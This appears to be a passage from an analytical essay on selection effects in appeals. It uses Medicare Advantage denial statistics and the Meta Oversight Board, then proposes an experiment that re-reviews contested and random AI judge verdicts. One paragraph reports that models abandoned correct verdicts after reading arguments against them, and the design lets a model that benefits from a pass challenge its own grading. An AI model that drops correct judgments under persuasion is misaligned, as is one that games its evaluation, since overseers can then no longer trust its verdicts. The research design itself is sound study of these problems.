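The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. A later report by the same office, based on a random sample of denials, produced a much lower figure. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled 250 denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed all the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The office estimated that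 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

The two figures cover different years, and the earlier one includes denied payments as well as denied requests for approval. The reviewers in 2019 also applied Medicare's rules to the existing records, while an insurer could consider new documents on appeal. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that patients chose strong cases to appeal.

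Appeals left many wrong denials in place. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13 per cent of the denials that year broke Medicare's rules, about 195,000 were wrong, and appeals corrected at most 44 per cent of them.

Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals in the same month. The overall reversal rate can therefore change when the mix of appealed denials changes, even if insurers decide each kind as before.

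In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment. The higher success rate would then reflect who appealed and not a higher rate of wrong denials.

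The most recent data are even harder to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the standard denials appealed in 2025. Federal rules required each insurer to publish its reversal rate but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports a rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

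These figures do not measure how often insurers approve care that a patient does not need. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and patients have little reason to appeal an approval, just as a model has little reason to challenge a pass.

In content moderation, the reviewer may also select the cases. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, hears only a small number of difficult or significant cases, mostly from users' appeals. The rate at which it overrules Meta is therefore an even weaker guide to the quality of ordinary moderation decisions.

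### An experiment with the same reviewers

The Medicare comparison comes close to testing the relitigation argument for individual verdicts, but insurers decided the appeals, while outside experts reviewed the random sample. A better test would give both groups of cases to the same reviewers.

Researchers could start with 20,000 stored verdicts on AI outputs and invite users, or a model that benefits from a pass, to contest them. They would draw 2,000 cases from the contested verdicts and another 2,000 at random from the whole collection. Reviewers would receive the cases in mixed order, without knowing the original verdict or how each case was chosen. A slower, more expert panel would establish the correct verdicts for both groups so the researchers could count the reviewers' mistakes.

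Samples of this size should be large enough. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a typical audit of ImageNet labels needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate an error rate of 8 per cent to within two percentage points.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 verdicts are wrong, that challengers contest exactly 2,000 verdicts, and that 800 of those are among the wrong ones. If the reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, the results would be:

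| | Chosen by challenge | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts reviewed** | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Wrong before review** | 800 | 200 |
| **Errors corrected** | 720 | 180 |
| **Errors introduced** | 120 | 180 |
| **Errors left in the whole collection** | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Challenges would be much better than random selection for choosing which cases to correct here. The random reviews would not reduce errors, because the reviewers are no more accurate than the original verdicts. But the random sample would contain about 1,800 uncontested verdicts, and the expert panel would find about 120 of them wrong. That implies about 1,200 errors among all 18,000 uncontested verdicts, which the challenges alone could not reveal.

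If only 200 of the contested verdicts were wrong, the two columns would be identical, and challengers would be no better at finding errors than random selection.

The researchers should also separate the effect of which cases are chosen from the effect of the objection itself. They could show the challenger's argument to half of the reviewers but not to the other half. For the random cases, a model could write an argument against each verdict. If reviewers abandoned many more correct verdicts after reading these arguments, as the models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment did, a developer might do better to let people request a review without arguing for a particular result.

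One round would test whether challenges find errors, but the relitigation argument is about many rounds. The researchers could return the corrected verdicts to the collection, use them to guide an AI judge's next 20,000 verdicts, and invite new challenges. After each round, the expert panel would check a new random sample. If the error rate in these samples stopped falling while challengers were still winning most of their cases, the remaining errors would mostly be ones that nobody contests.
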